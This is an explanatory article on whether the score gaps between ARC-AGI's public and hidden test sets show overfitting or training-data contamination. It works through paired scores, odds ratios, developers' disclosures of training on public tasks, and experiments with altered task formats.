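# Do score gaps between ARC's public and hidden test sets show overfitting?

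## What are ARC's public, semi-private and private test sets?

ARC-AGI, short for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks for comparing AI systems. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, released the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series, tests companies' models on it and runs a yearly competition with prize money. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player must work out.

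ARC Prize publishes some ARC tasks and keeps others hidden. Many systems score higher on the published tasks, which raises the suspicion of overfitting, where a system is fitted to particular known tasks and its score overstates how well it does on new ones. Whether the gap supports that suspicion depends a good deal on what the sets contain and who has had access to them.

### A task and its two attempts

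A grid task contains a handful of worked examples, each with an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule makes from it. The test-taker, human or machine, has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The invented task below is much smaller and easier than most real ones. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

```
          Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

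Input     0 0 0        0 0 0        8 0 0        0 0 0
          3 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0        0 7 0
          0 0 0        5 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0

Output    0 0 0        0 0 0        8 8 8          ?
          3 3 3        0 0 0        0 0 0
          0 0 0        5 5 5        0 0 0
```

In all three examples, a coloured cell at the left edge spreads along its row. Two rules fit these examples equally well, but they give different answers for the test input, where the coloured cell is in the middle. If the colour fills the whole row, the middle row of the answer is 7 7 7, but if it only spreads to the right, that row is 0 7 7.

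The test-taker can submit two answers for each test input. ARC Prize (2025), on the page that launched ARC-AGI-2, says it allows a second answer because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and others may be ambiguous by mistake. The original rules in Chollet (2019) allowed three answers, so the oldest scores are not always comparable with later ones.

The test-taker builds the answer from an empty grid, choosing its height, width and colours, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Some tasks have more than one test input, and then every answer has to be right. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the median task has three worked examples.

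### Why the tasks have to be new

The official repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, counts a task as solved only if the test-taker produces the right answer on seeing the task for the first time. Much of the benchmark's logic depends on this condition, because Chollet's 2019 paper treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills rather than skill at any given task. A developer can make a system good at a known task with enough practice or data, so a high score on that task is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

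Chollet also wanted the tasks to be new to the people who build the system, a requirement called "developer-aware generalization". A programmer who has seen the invented task, for example, can write a function that spreads a colour along a row. The program will then solve the task, but the programmer will have worked out the rule. ARC Prize warned in its 2024 blog post *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that creators who know the problems "risk encoding their intelligence into the solution".

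Secrecy would not help much if the hidden tasks repeated the public ones, so the makers also try to give every task its own rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARC-AGI-2* how reviewers compared the benchmark's candidate tasks by eye. The reviewers counted two tasks as redundant if a single program would probably solve both, and they settled the flagged pairs by consensus.

Test-takers do need some background, which ARC's makers call Core Knowledge. It includes the notion of an object, simple counting and basic geometry, which children acquire before about the age of four. The public training tasks are meant to demonstrate these concepts. ARC Prize compares working through them to learning the symbols of school mathematics, and the evaluation tasks to doing algebra with those symbols.

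### What each set contains, and who sees it

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who sees the tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone | Showing the format and basic concepts; training systems |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone | Letting researchers test their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize; the tasks also pass through the servers of companies whose models it tests | Scoring commercial models; in the 2025 competition, also the running leaderboard |
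| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | Scoring competition entries that run offline |

The ARC-AGI-2 numbers come from the launch page, and the repository lists the same numbers for the public sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) instead lists 400 training tasks and no public evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's 2019 paper lists 200 private tasks, while later materials list 100 private and 100 semi-private tasks.

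Both public sets are on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with their answers. ARC Prize intends the public evaluation tasks for systems that have never seen them, but it can't enforce this because anyone can download them. Some of the public tasks may also be older than their release date. When the makers sorted the ARC-AGI-2 tasks into sets, they favored newly written tasks for the hidden sets and left previously published ones in the public sets.

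To be tested on the private set, a competitor submits a program to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, which runs it on a machine without internet access. In the 2025 contest, each entry had twelve hours on four graphics processors to attempt 240 tasks, 120 semi-private and 120 private. The competitor gets a score back and never sees the tasks.

This arrangement excludes closed commercial models such as GPT-4o or Claude. Their makers do not release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so ARC Prize cannot run the models on an offline machine. It would have to send each task over the internet to the company's servers, and the company could in principle store the task and train on it. Models with downloadable weights can run offline, so the competition admits them if they fit within its limits on computing power.

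Many people still wanted to know how commercial models would do, so in mid-2024 the organisation introduced a semi-private set of 100 more tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, it selected these tasks by hand for testing closed models. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that they are used so that the private set remains intact if they leak. The set is called only "semi-private" because ARC Prize can't rule out leaks. It requires the companies it tests to agree not to retain the data, but its testing policy acknowledges that some leakage over time is possible.

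Scores can leak information about even the private set. The four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 all used the same 100 private tasks for their running leaderboards, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors received about 10,000 scores on them. Suppose a team adds only a function that spreads colours along rows, and its score rises by one task. The team has learned something about a task it has never seen. One such hint helps very little, but thousands of them, over several years and many teams, could tune programs to the quirks of those 100 tasks. For the 2025 competition, ARC Prize moved the running leaderboard to the semi-private set and withheld the private scores until the contest had closed.

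ARC-AGI-3 keeps the same broad division, with a public demonstration set of games and hidden sets for scoring.

### The evaluation gap, and three things called overfitting

The evaluation gap is a system's score on the public evaluation set minus its score on a hidden set, in percentage points. For example, a system that solved 240 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 (60%) and 45 of the 100 semi-private ones (45%) would have a gap of 15 points. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, calls this the "public-private gap" and lists reporting public and private scores separately as a standard evaluation practice.

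A score gap alone does not show its cause. When ARC Prize noticed in 2024 that the sets did not seem equally hard, it offered four possible explanations: the sets are small, models may be contaminated, solutions may overfit the public examples, and the public tasks may be easier.

Contamination means that test tasks, their answers or close relatives of them are present in a model's training data. It can occur without overfitting, and overfitting can occur without it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. For example, a task may appear once among the trillions of words in a model's training data without the model learning anything useful from it. The model is then contaminated, but its score is still fair. An entirely handwritten program has no training data to contaminate, but it can still overfit badly.

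"Overfitting" itself covers at least three different things in discussions of ARC, and they leave different traces in the scores.

The crudest is recall. Companies train language models on GitHub, which holds the public answers and past contest programs that solve many of the tasks. A model that had memorized the invented task above could produce its answer without using the examples. Recall should produce a large gap between public and hidden scores, because memorized answers don't help with tasks that were never published.

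Developers can also overfit by hand. According to the repository, developers should not look at the evaluation tasks during development or keep modifying a program based on its evaluation score. If a developer tries twenty settings and keeps the one that solves the most public tasks, its advantage comes partly from a better method and partly from quirks of those particular tasks.

Hand-tuning a solver on public tasks need not be dishonest. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) openly discloses that its developers designed their solver using the training tasks and the 120 public evaluation tasks. They used the evaluation tasks to fix the final configuration, including the number of candidate answers the system generates. They then had the solver scored on semi-private tasks that had played no part in the design, which is what a hidden set is for. One would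 expect hand-tuning to produce a moderate gap, because the real improvements carry over to hidden tasks but the lucky fits do not.

The third thing, which Chollet and colleagues call knowledge-dependent overfitting, is harder to see. A system gains on hidden tasks because it has trained on a lot of similar public material, without having seen the hidden tasks themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent new tasks in the ARC style, has it solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. The loop can produce millions of tasks. With that many, almost any hidden task closely resembles one in the training data, so the model has little left to work out. By the end of 2024, researchers had already released one collection of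 400,000 artificial ARC-like tasks.

Training of this kind should leave little or no gap, because it raises the public and the hidden score together.

This is arguably not overfitting by the ordinary definition. A pupil who practises a thousand equations and then solves an unseen one has learned algebra. Likewise, the hidden tasks are new to the model, and its score on them is a fair estimate of how it would do on more tasks of the same sort. But the score may overstate the ability ARC was built to measure, which is coping with problems that nobody has prepared for. Chollet and his colleagues accept that newer models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, and they call this genuine progress. They object to public and hidden tasks that resemble each other too closely. This is a problem for test designers, who also need some similarity between the sets to compare scores. ARC-AGI-2's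 designers deliberately matched its evaluation sets in difficulty for that reason.

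## How large are the gaps, and does overfitting explain them?

Most of the paired scores date from 2024, when ARC Prize ran a leaderboard for commercial models and scored entries on both the public and the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues list eight such pairs. ARC Prize gives a ninth for icecuber, the program that won the first ARC contest in 2020. Newer models score far higher than all nine systems, so these scores are now useful mainly for studying the gaps.

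| System | How it worked | Public (%) | Semi-private (%) | Gap | Standard error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | OpenAI reasoning model | 82.8 | 75.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| MIT and Cornell | Test-time training, after training on 400,000 artificial tasks | 62.8 | 47.5 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Jeremy Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing and revising programs | 58.5 | 53.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
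| Ryan Greenblatt | GPT-4o writing thousands of programs per task | 42 | 43 | −1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| icecuber | Handwritten program search | 39 | 17 | 22 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI reasoning model, prompted directly | 21 | 18 | 3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted directly | 21 | 14 | 7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted directly | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Prompted directly | 8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

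The last two columns are calculated from the scores and the set sizes, and are not ARC Prize's own figures. The MIT and Cornell entry combined the work of two groups, one led by Ekin Akyürek. It used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a test task's worked examples before the model answers that task.

Eight of the nine systems did better on the public tasks. ARC Prize gives four possible causes: small samples, contamination, overfitting to public examples, and easier public tasks. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern in these numbers.

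### How much could be luck?

The semi-private set has only 100 tasks, and a different hundred would have moved every score by a few points. The standard error of a gap estimates how large this effect is:

```
standard error = sqrt( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )
```

Here p1 and p2 are the public and hidden scores as fractions, and n1 and n2 are the numbers of tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public term is 0.21 × 0.79 / 400, or about 0.0004, and the hidden term is 0.14 × 0.86 / 100, or about 0.0012. The square root of their sum is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Three quarters of the sum comes from the hidden set, so adding public tasks would barely improve the estimate's precision.

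If the two sets were equally hard for a system, chance would produce a gap of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty. Claude's 7-point gap is smaller than that, as are most of the others. The MIT and Cornell gap is 2.8 standard errors and icecuber's is nearly five, so chance is a poor explanation for those two.

The nine gaps are not independent results, because all the systems faced the same tasks, so luck could still explain why eight of them point the same way. If the 100 semi-private tasks happened to include many hard ones, every system would have lost points on them. That bad luck would affect scores in the same way as deliberately making the hidden set harder, so these two of the four causes overlap.

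### Harder tasks or an overfitted system?

Harder hidden tasks should lower nearly every system's score, so a gap that most systems share suggests that the hidden tasks are harder. If one system's gap is much larger than the rest, the cause is probably specific to that system.

Percentage points are a bad unit for this comparison because GPT-4o solved only 9% of the public tasks and so could not have lost more than 9 points. Odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed, avoid this problem. GPT-4o's odds were 9 to 91 (0.099) on the public set and 5 to 95 (0.053) on the semi-private set. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. The MIT and Cornell system's odds were 1.69 and 0.90, which also give a ratio of about 1.9. By this measure, the 4-point gap and the 15-point gap are about the same size. GPT-4o's ratio is very rough because it rests on five solved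 tasks, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.7 to 4.9.

Icecuber's ratio is 3.1, while the median for the other eight systems is about 1.6. At the median ratio, icecuber would have scored about 29% on the semi-private tasks instead of 17%. So roughly half of its 22-point gap looks like the drop other systems also had, and the rest seems specific to icecuber. The same calculation predicts about 51% for the MIT and Cornell system, which scored 47.5%. That shortfall is within sampling error, although the system's full gap exceeds the ten points that ARC Prize then allowed before calling a score overfit.

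Contamination cannot explain icecuber's extra loss. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the program searched by brute force over handcrafted primitives, which are small operations on grids. Such a program tries combinations of primitives until one turns every example input into the right output. It has no pretraining, so it could not have learned the public answers from GitHub.

Its author, however, could look at the public tasks while choosing which operations to write. Fitting the library to those tasks better than to the hidden ones would be overfitting by hand, and it would produce this kind of gap. The gap could also arise without overfitting. ARC's makers wrote the public evaluation tasks first, and these may need shorter programs. A brute-force search's score would then drop more on the hidden tasks than a language model's, even if nobody had tuned the search to the public ones. The scores are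 consistent with both explanations.

Contamination still does not easily explain why the largest gap belongs to a program with no training data. Greenblatt's and Berman's systems used commercial models, the kind most exposed to the public answers, and their ratios are only 1.0 and 1.2. If recall were the main cause, we would expect these systems to have larger gaps than that program.

Two systems have scores on all three sets. Icecuber scored 39% on the public tasks, 17% on the semi-private and about 20% on the private ones. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest with test-time training, solved 72.5 of 100 public tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues, and scored 53.5% on the private set. Chollet and colleagues later reported a semi-private score of 56% for the same system. For both systems, the two hidden scores are within three points of each other and the public score is much higher.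 If years of feedback from the private set had helped the ARChitects much, one might expect their private score to be higher than their semi-private score. It was slightly lower, though a 2.5-point difference between sets of 100 tasks means very little.

A gap shared by all the language models could mean that the hidden tasks are harder, or that the models had all seen the public answers to a similar degree. Human scores could settle the matter, since people taking the test have not memorized the public answers on GitHub, but the human data for ARC-AGI-1 are too patchy. Two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. In a New York University study, 99% of the public tasks were solved by at least one of ten crowd workers. These results come from different people and use different measures. Chollet and colleagues had only "anecdotal evidence" that the sets differ in difficulty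 for humans, and otherwise inferred it from AI systems' scores, which are what the difference in difficulty is supposed to explain.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small model from 2025, offers a better test. It has 27 million parameters, and its maker, Sapient, trained it only on ARC-style puzzles. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation set. When ARC Prize ran the model on the semi-private tasks, it scored 32%, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

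The odds ratio is about 1.5. At the typical ratio of 1.6, the model would have scored 30%. So a model that was not trained on GitHub lost about as much as the commercial models did, as expected if the hidden tasks are harder. One model can't prove this, since its ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.3, but the result is evidence against contamination as the main cause of the shared gap.

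ARC Prize also saw no sign of serious overfitting. It had expected a small drop, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, and it described the 9-point drop as "on the high side of normal variation". The standard error is 5.3 points, so that description seems fair. ARC Prize added that an overfit model's score could have fallen to about 10% or less.

That figure was an example, not a formal threshold, but it is far too lenient as a guide to overfitting. A fall from 41% to 10% has an odds ratio of about 6, twice icecuber's. Icecuber is the most likely case of overfitting in the 2024 list, yet it still scored 17%, so it would not have counted as overfitting by that standard.

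The model's design also made a collapse unlikely. It gives each puzzle an identifier and learns which transformation belongs to it, so it can only answer puzzles whose identifiers were in its training data. Testing it on hidden tasks therefore requires training it on those tasks' worked examples. This is legitimate, since the training data doesn't include the test answers, and it accounts for most of the performance. When ARC Prize trained the model only on the worked examples of the 400 public evaluation tasks, it still scored 31% on those tasks.

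Memorizing public puzzles would do little harm on the hidden set, because the model learns the hidden puzzles afresh. Any overfitting would more likely come from design choices, such as how many times the model revises an answer or how many rotated and recoloured copies of each puzzle it trains on. Developers who pick these settings by their public score might gain a few points that do not carry over to the hidden set, which could account for part of the 9-point drop.

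### ARC-AGI-2: sets matched on people

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues at ARC Prize collected the human data that the first version lacked, testing 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. They calculated the share of participants who completely solved each candidate task, then sorted the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets whose average shares differed by no more than one percentage point. Only two to ten people attempted each task, so the figures for single tasks are rough. The averages over 120 tasks are much more reliable, though the true difference could be somewhat more than one point.

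This calibration removes the simplest explanation other than overfitting, that the hidden tasks are harder for everyone. The sets are still not random draws from one pool, since the hidden sets got more of the newly written tasks. Even if three quarters of people solve an old published task and three quarters solve a new one, the old task may be easier for a model. A model trained on the old task has an advantage that no human test would detect. The old task may also have a shorter program as its solution, since the makers wanted ARC-AGI-2 to resist brute-force search. Random assignment would have spread such differences evenly across the sets, apart from chance, but the makers gave that up to get hidden tasks with less exposure, which was probably sensible.

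Pairs of scores are harder to find for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025), in its review of that year's contest, gives only one ARC-AGI-2 score, 8%, for the Tiny Recursive Model, a prizewinning network with 7 million parameters, so we can't calculate a gap from it. The review lists Ronan McGovern's adaptation of that model as an honourable mention, without scores. Two other systems do have a pair of scores, and two contest entries have scores that seem to come from both hidden sets.

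| System | Sets compared | Scores (%) | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johan Land's solver | Public, semi-private | 76.1, 72.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Poetiq | Public, semi-private | 61, 54 | 7 | 6.4 |
| NVARC | Semi-private, private | 27.6, 24.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| MindsAI | Semi-private, private | 15.4, 12.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Land's solver is the one whose developer chose its final settings using the public evaluation tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* attributes the solver's gap to the ordinary loss on unseen tasks and to two problems with the conditions of the hidden test. OpenAI's zero data retention mode disabled the model's use of tools, and many requests failed because OpenAI's service was unstable. The gap is only 3.2 points, with a standard error of 5.6, so chance alone could easily explain it. But ARC Prize's list of four possible causes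 omits test conditions, which could matter for other systems.

The Poetiq pair is weaker evidence. Poetiq is a startup whose software uses a commercial model to draft, check and revise answers. ARC Prize verified the 54%, but the 61% comes from the news site Aigazine. Aigazine describes a system that combines Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, while ARC Prize describes one built on Gemini 3 Pro alone, so the two scores may belong to different configurations. Even if the two scores are accurate and comparable, the gap is only about one standard error.

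The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Poetiq itself found many language models doing significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, and it names data contamination as the likely cause. On ARC-AGI-1, harder hidden tasks would produce the same drops. That explanation is weaker on ARC-AGI-2, where a large gap across many models would be good evidence of exposure to the public tasks. The table doesn't show such a pattern, because it has only two pairs of scores and the gaps are small.

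The contest entries help show how large an ordinary gap is. NVARC, the 2025 winner, scored 24.03% on the private set, while IntuitionLabs lists it at 27.64%, probably its score on the running, semi-private leaderboard. MindsAI scored 12.64% on the private set, and ARC Prize also mentions 15.42%, probably its semi-private score too. If so, the two teams' scores differed by 3.6 and 2.8 points between two sets of hidden, calibrated tasks that no competitor had seen.

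Chance can explain differences of that size. Selection may have added to them, because teams could submit many versions and keep whichever scored best on the running leaderboard. A three-point gap between a public and a hidden set is not evidence that a system has memorized anything.

### ARC-AGI-3: sets made unequal on purpose

The public and hidden sets in ARC-AGI-3 are no longer meant to match. The 25 public games are meant to be easier than the hidden ones, for both people and AI, and the 55 semi-private games are designed to use a wider range of mechanics. Scores should therefore be higher on the public set even without overfitting.

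OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed that pattern. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official test software. It scored 7.78% on the semi-private games, according to the website Agentpedia, a gap of 5.5 points.

The standard-error formula does not apply here because it assumes that each score is the share of tasks solved. A model's credit on each level is instead the square of the ratio of human moves to its own, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. One public game played at the human level is worth 4 points of the total, so doing well on one or two extra games would account for the whole gap.

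The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut the oldest part of a long game from what the model could see. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize the earlier play, the public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That 25-point gain is more than four times the gap between the public and hidden scores, so the two scores on this version of ARC are comparable only if both come from the same set-up.

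Overfitting to the public games is easy to produce. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves, but it has no moves to replay on hidden games. By contrast, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scores 62.7% on the hidden, semi-private games with the standard software and 99.9% with a version that preserves its reasoning. Even a perfect public score would be only 0.1 percentage points higher than the second result.

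## Did public ARC tasks enter training data, and would a hidden set reveal it?

Some developers have said that they trained models on public ARC tasks. For most other models, the evidence of such training is indirect. No one knows how much the training raised the scores in either case.

### What developers have disclosed

ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that many leading language models were well known to have trained on data from GitHub, where the public tasks and their answers are posted. Commercial models in general have therefore probably seen the tasks, but companies filter the data they collect, so any particular model may not have.

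OpenAI has been more specific about o3 preview, which ARC Prize tested in December 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI trained it on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks. A later post, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), gives the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that meant 75% of all 800 public tasks, the training data would have included at least 200 evaluation tasks. The earlier wording is more precise and probably correct.

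A version of o3 preview without the ARC training would have shown how much those tasks helped, but ARC Prize had not tested one. The nearest substitute is the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely. The released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at low reasoning and 53% at medium, while the preview had scored 75.7% and 87.5% at its two settings.

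The drop doesn't isolate the effect of the 300 practice tasks, because OpenAI had also changed the underlying model, added image input, tuned it for chat and given it less computing power. The reduction in computing power alone could explain a good part of the drop, since the preview had gained 12 points when it used 172 times as much. At the medium setting, the model also failed to answer seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong.

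Anthropic has disclosed training on public evaluation tasks as well. The changelog of the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic had mixed the public training and evaluation tasks, split them again and trained on the new split. The first version of the card also showed scores on the public evaluation set, so the model probably earned some of those points on tasks it had trained on. Anthropic replaced them with scores on the semi-private set. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) note a similar report of ARC training for Claude Opus 4.6 and think other leading models have probably had the same exposure.

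Contest teams also train on public tasks. MindsAI, which had the highest private score of the 2024 contest at 55.5%, pretrained its model on the public evaluation set and on artificial tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues.

Developers are supposed to train on ARC's public training set. Training on the public evaluation set defeats that set's purpose, but it mostly distorts the public score. MindsAI's model still had to solve 100 private tasks it had never seen. If it had scored 95% on the public tasks, the 40-point gap would have meant only that it remembered its training data, and its 55.5% on the private tasks would have been just as fair. A leak is different because it puts the hidden tasks themselves into the training data, which inflates the hidden score too.

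### Colour names in Gemini's reasoning

ARC's makers think exposure has already affected the hidden scores. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues assert that knowledge-dependent overfitting is now occurring on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They cite as evidence a passage that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think produced while ARC Prize was testing it.

Language models receive ARC grids as lists of digits, while people see each digit as an arbitrarily assigned colour. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet a model's reasoning matched two digits to their correct colours: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid".

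This is unlikely to be a lucky guess, because other colour numberings exist. In the standard codes for coloured terminal text, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model had almost certainly learned ARC's convention and recognized the format from the grids alone.

The model must have learned that 6 is magenta from material about ARC, such as a solver program or a paper, because the task files contain digits and no colour names. A model trained on such material was quite possibly trained on the task files too, but the passage is not direct evidence of that, and it does not show that the model had memorized any answers.

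It also does not show any effect on the score. Knowing that 6 is magenta does not reveal a task's rule, and the evidence is one excerpt from one model, with no comparison to the model's performance when it does not recognize the format. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the size of the effect or tell whether companies caused it by accident or on purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* repeated the example three months later but changed "we assert" to "we believe".

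Familiarity with the format had not helped earlier models much. The tasks had been on GitHub since 2019, yet GPT-4o scored only 5% on the semi-private set in 2024. The released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same grids and colours as ARC-AGI-1. If overfitting explains much of the later progress, it probably comes from something more intensive, such as training on huge numbers of ARC-like tasks. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, openly relied on artificial tasks. Commercial labs plausibly did the same on a large scale, but this is a guess.

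### Why a small gap cannot rule it out

A hidden set may not expose training on huge numbers of ARC-like tasks, because that training can raise public and hidden scores together. Suppose there are two models that, before any exposure to ARC, could each solve 40% of the public tasks, 40% of the hidden tasks and 40% of some unfamiliar kind of puzzle. One then memorizes the answers to half of the public tasks it couldn't solve, and the other practises on a million ARC-like tasks.

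| Invented model | Public (%) | Hidden (%) | Gap | Unfamiliar puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls public answers | 70 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Has practised the format | 70 | 70 | 0 | 40 |

The gap between public and hidden scores identifies the model that recalls answers, but it doesn't distinguish the practised model from one whose reasoning has improved generally, since both would score 70% on both sets.

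Some experimental evidence suggests that memorizing a test item helps a model only on that item. *Hubble* (2025) planted test questions in the training data of language models, then tested the models on near-copies of the planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of sentence comprehension. Training on a question did not help with its near-copy. These were sentences rather than grids, so the result is only suggestive for ARC.

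Practice may not raise public and hidden scores equally, though. Each ARC task is meant to have its own rule, so practice may help with some hidden tasks and not others. An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* shows how uneven the benefit can be. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses, software that guides a model's play, using three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on the remaining public games, which the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one unseen game and stayed at 0% on another.

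The specialized harness would have shown almost no gap on a hidden set of games like the first, but a huge one on games like the second. How much we can learn from a small gap therefore depends on how closely the hidden tasks resemble the practice material. Nobody outside the companies can check that resemblance for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers who want to test generalization should make hidden tasks unlike anything public.

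The newest models' high scores also leave less room for a gap. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists semi-private scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, so even perfect public scores would produce gaps of only 2.5 and 9.6 points.

Chollet and colleagues grant that solving new tasks after such practice is still a kind of generalization. But Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so the amount of practice matters. A model that reaches 70% after 300 practice tasks has learned far more efficiently than one that needed three million, yet both get the same score. ARC Prize publishes the cost of solving each task, but this covers only the computing used during the test, not the training beforehand.

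### Experiments with altered tasks

Researchers can also look for overfitting without a hidden set by changing how a public task looks while keeping its rule. This avoids the main problem with comparing different sets, which is that a lower score could be due to harder rules.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They replaced every digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and an at sign for 3. They ran the model on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 twice with digits and twice with symbols, at medium reasoning effort.

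| Public evaluation set | Run | Digits (%) | Symbols (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8 | 67.1 | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5 | 16.8 | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 10.0 |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is too large and too consistent to be chance. The ARC-AGI-2 result is less certain because it comes from only 120 tasks and the two drops are rather different. Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted GPT-5.2 to the digits.

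That may be so, but a model that had never seen ARC might also do worse with symbols, because grids of punctuation are rarer in ordinary text than grids of digits. Language models also read text in chunks called tokens, and punctuation marks may merge with nearby brackets and commas in ways that digits don't. Changing which digit stands for which colour would have been a cleaner test, because it breaks ARC's colour convention and changes little else.

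Colours written as digits also offer shortcuts that symbols do not. In their main experiments, Beger and colleagues gave models ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style problems, and asked for the rule along with the answer. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. About 21% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that fitted the examples but missed the intended idea, compared with 4% for people. A model can find such shortcuts without any training on ARC, and would lose some of them if symbols replaced the digits.

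GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the digits. A model that mainly recalled answers as strings of digits would probably have lost more, unless it first translated the symbols back into digits, which a reasoning model could do.

The same researchers also gave models the ConceptARC tasks as images. At medium effort and without tools, o3 fell from 77.1% on text to 5.6% on images. Much of this drop came from misreading the images, and the models often misjudged the size of the grid. o3 still stated the intended rule in 29% of the image tasks it got wrong. A large drop after a change of format is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the model can read the new format well.

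In the *PotARCin* experiments, Beger and colleagues kept the digits the same but changed what the models had to do. They used the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, on which GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 84% and 89% in the usual format. They asked five models to apply each task's rule in five other ways, such as writing a program for it or working backwards from an output grid to a possible input. The models succeeded in all five ways on only 21% to 58% of the tasks.

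A model that had memorized the published answers might well show this pattern, but so might a slightly unreliable model that had not memorized them. A model with a 90% chance of passing each part independently would pass all five only 59% of the time.

One part of the test comes closer to detecting recall. The models had to create a new example of each rule, and some of their examples exactly matched ones in a published collection. When Beger and colleagues excluded these matches, accuracy on this part fell by 3.4 to 7.6 points. The models may have been reproducing examples from their training data, but they also tended to give the simplest valid example they could, and simple examples will sometimes match by coincidence.

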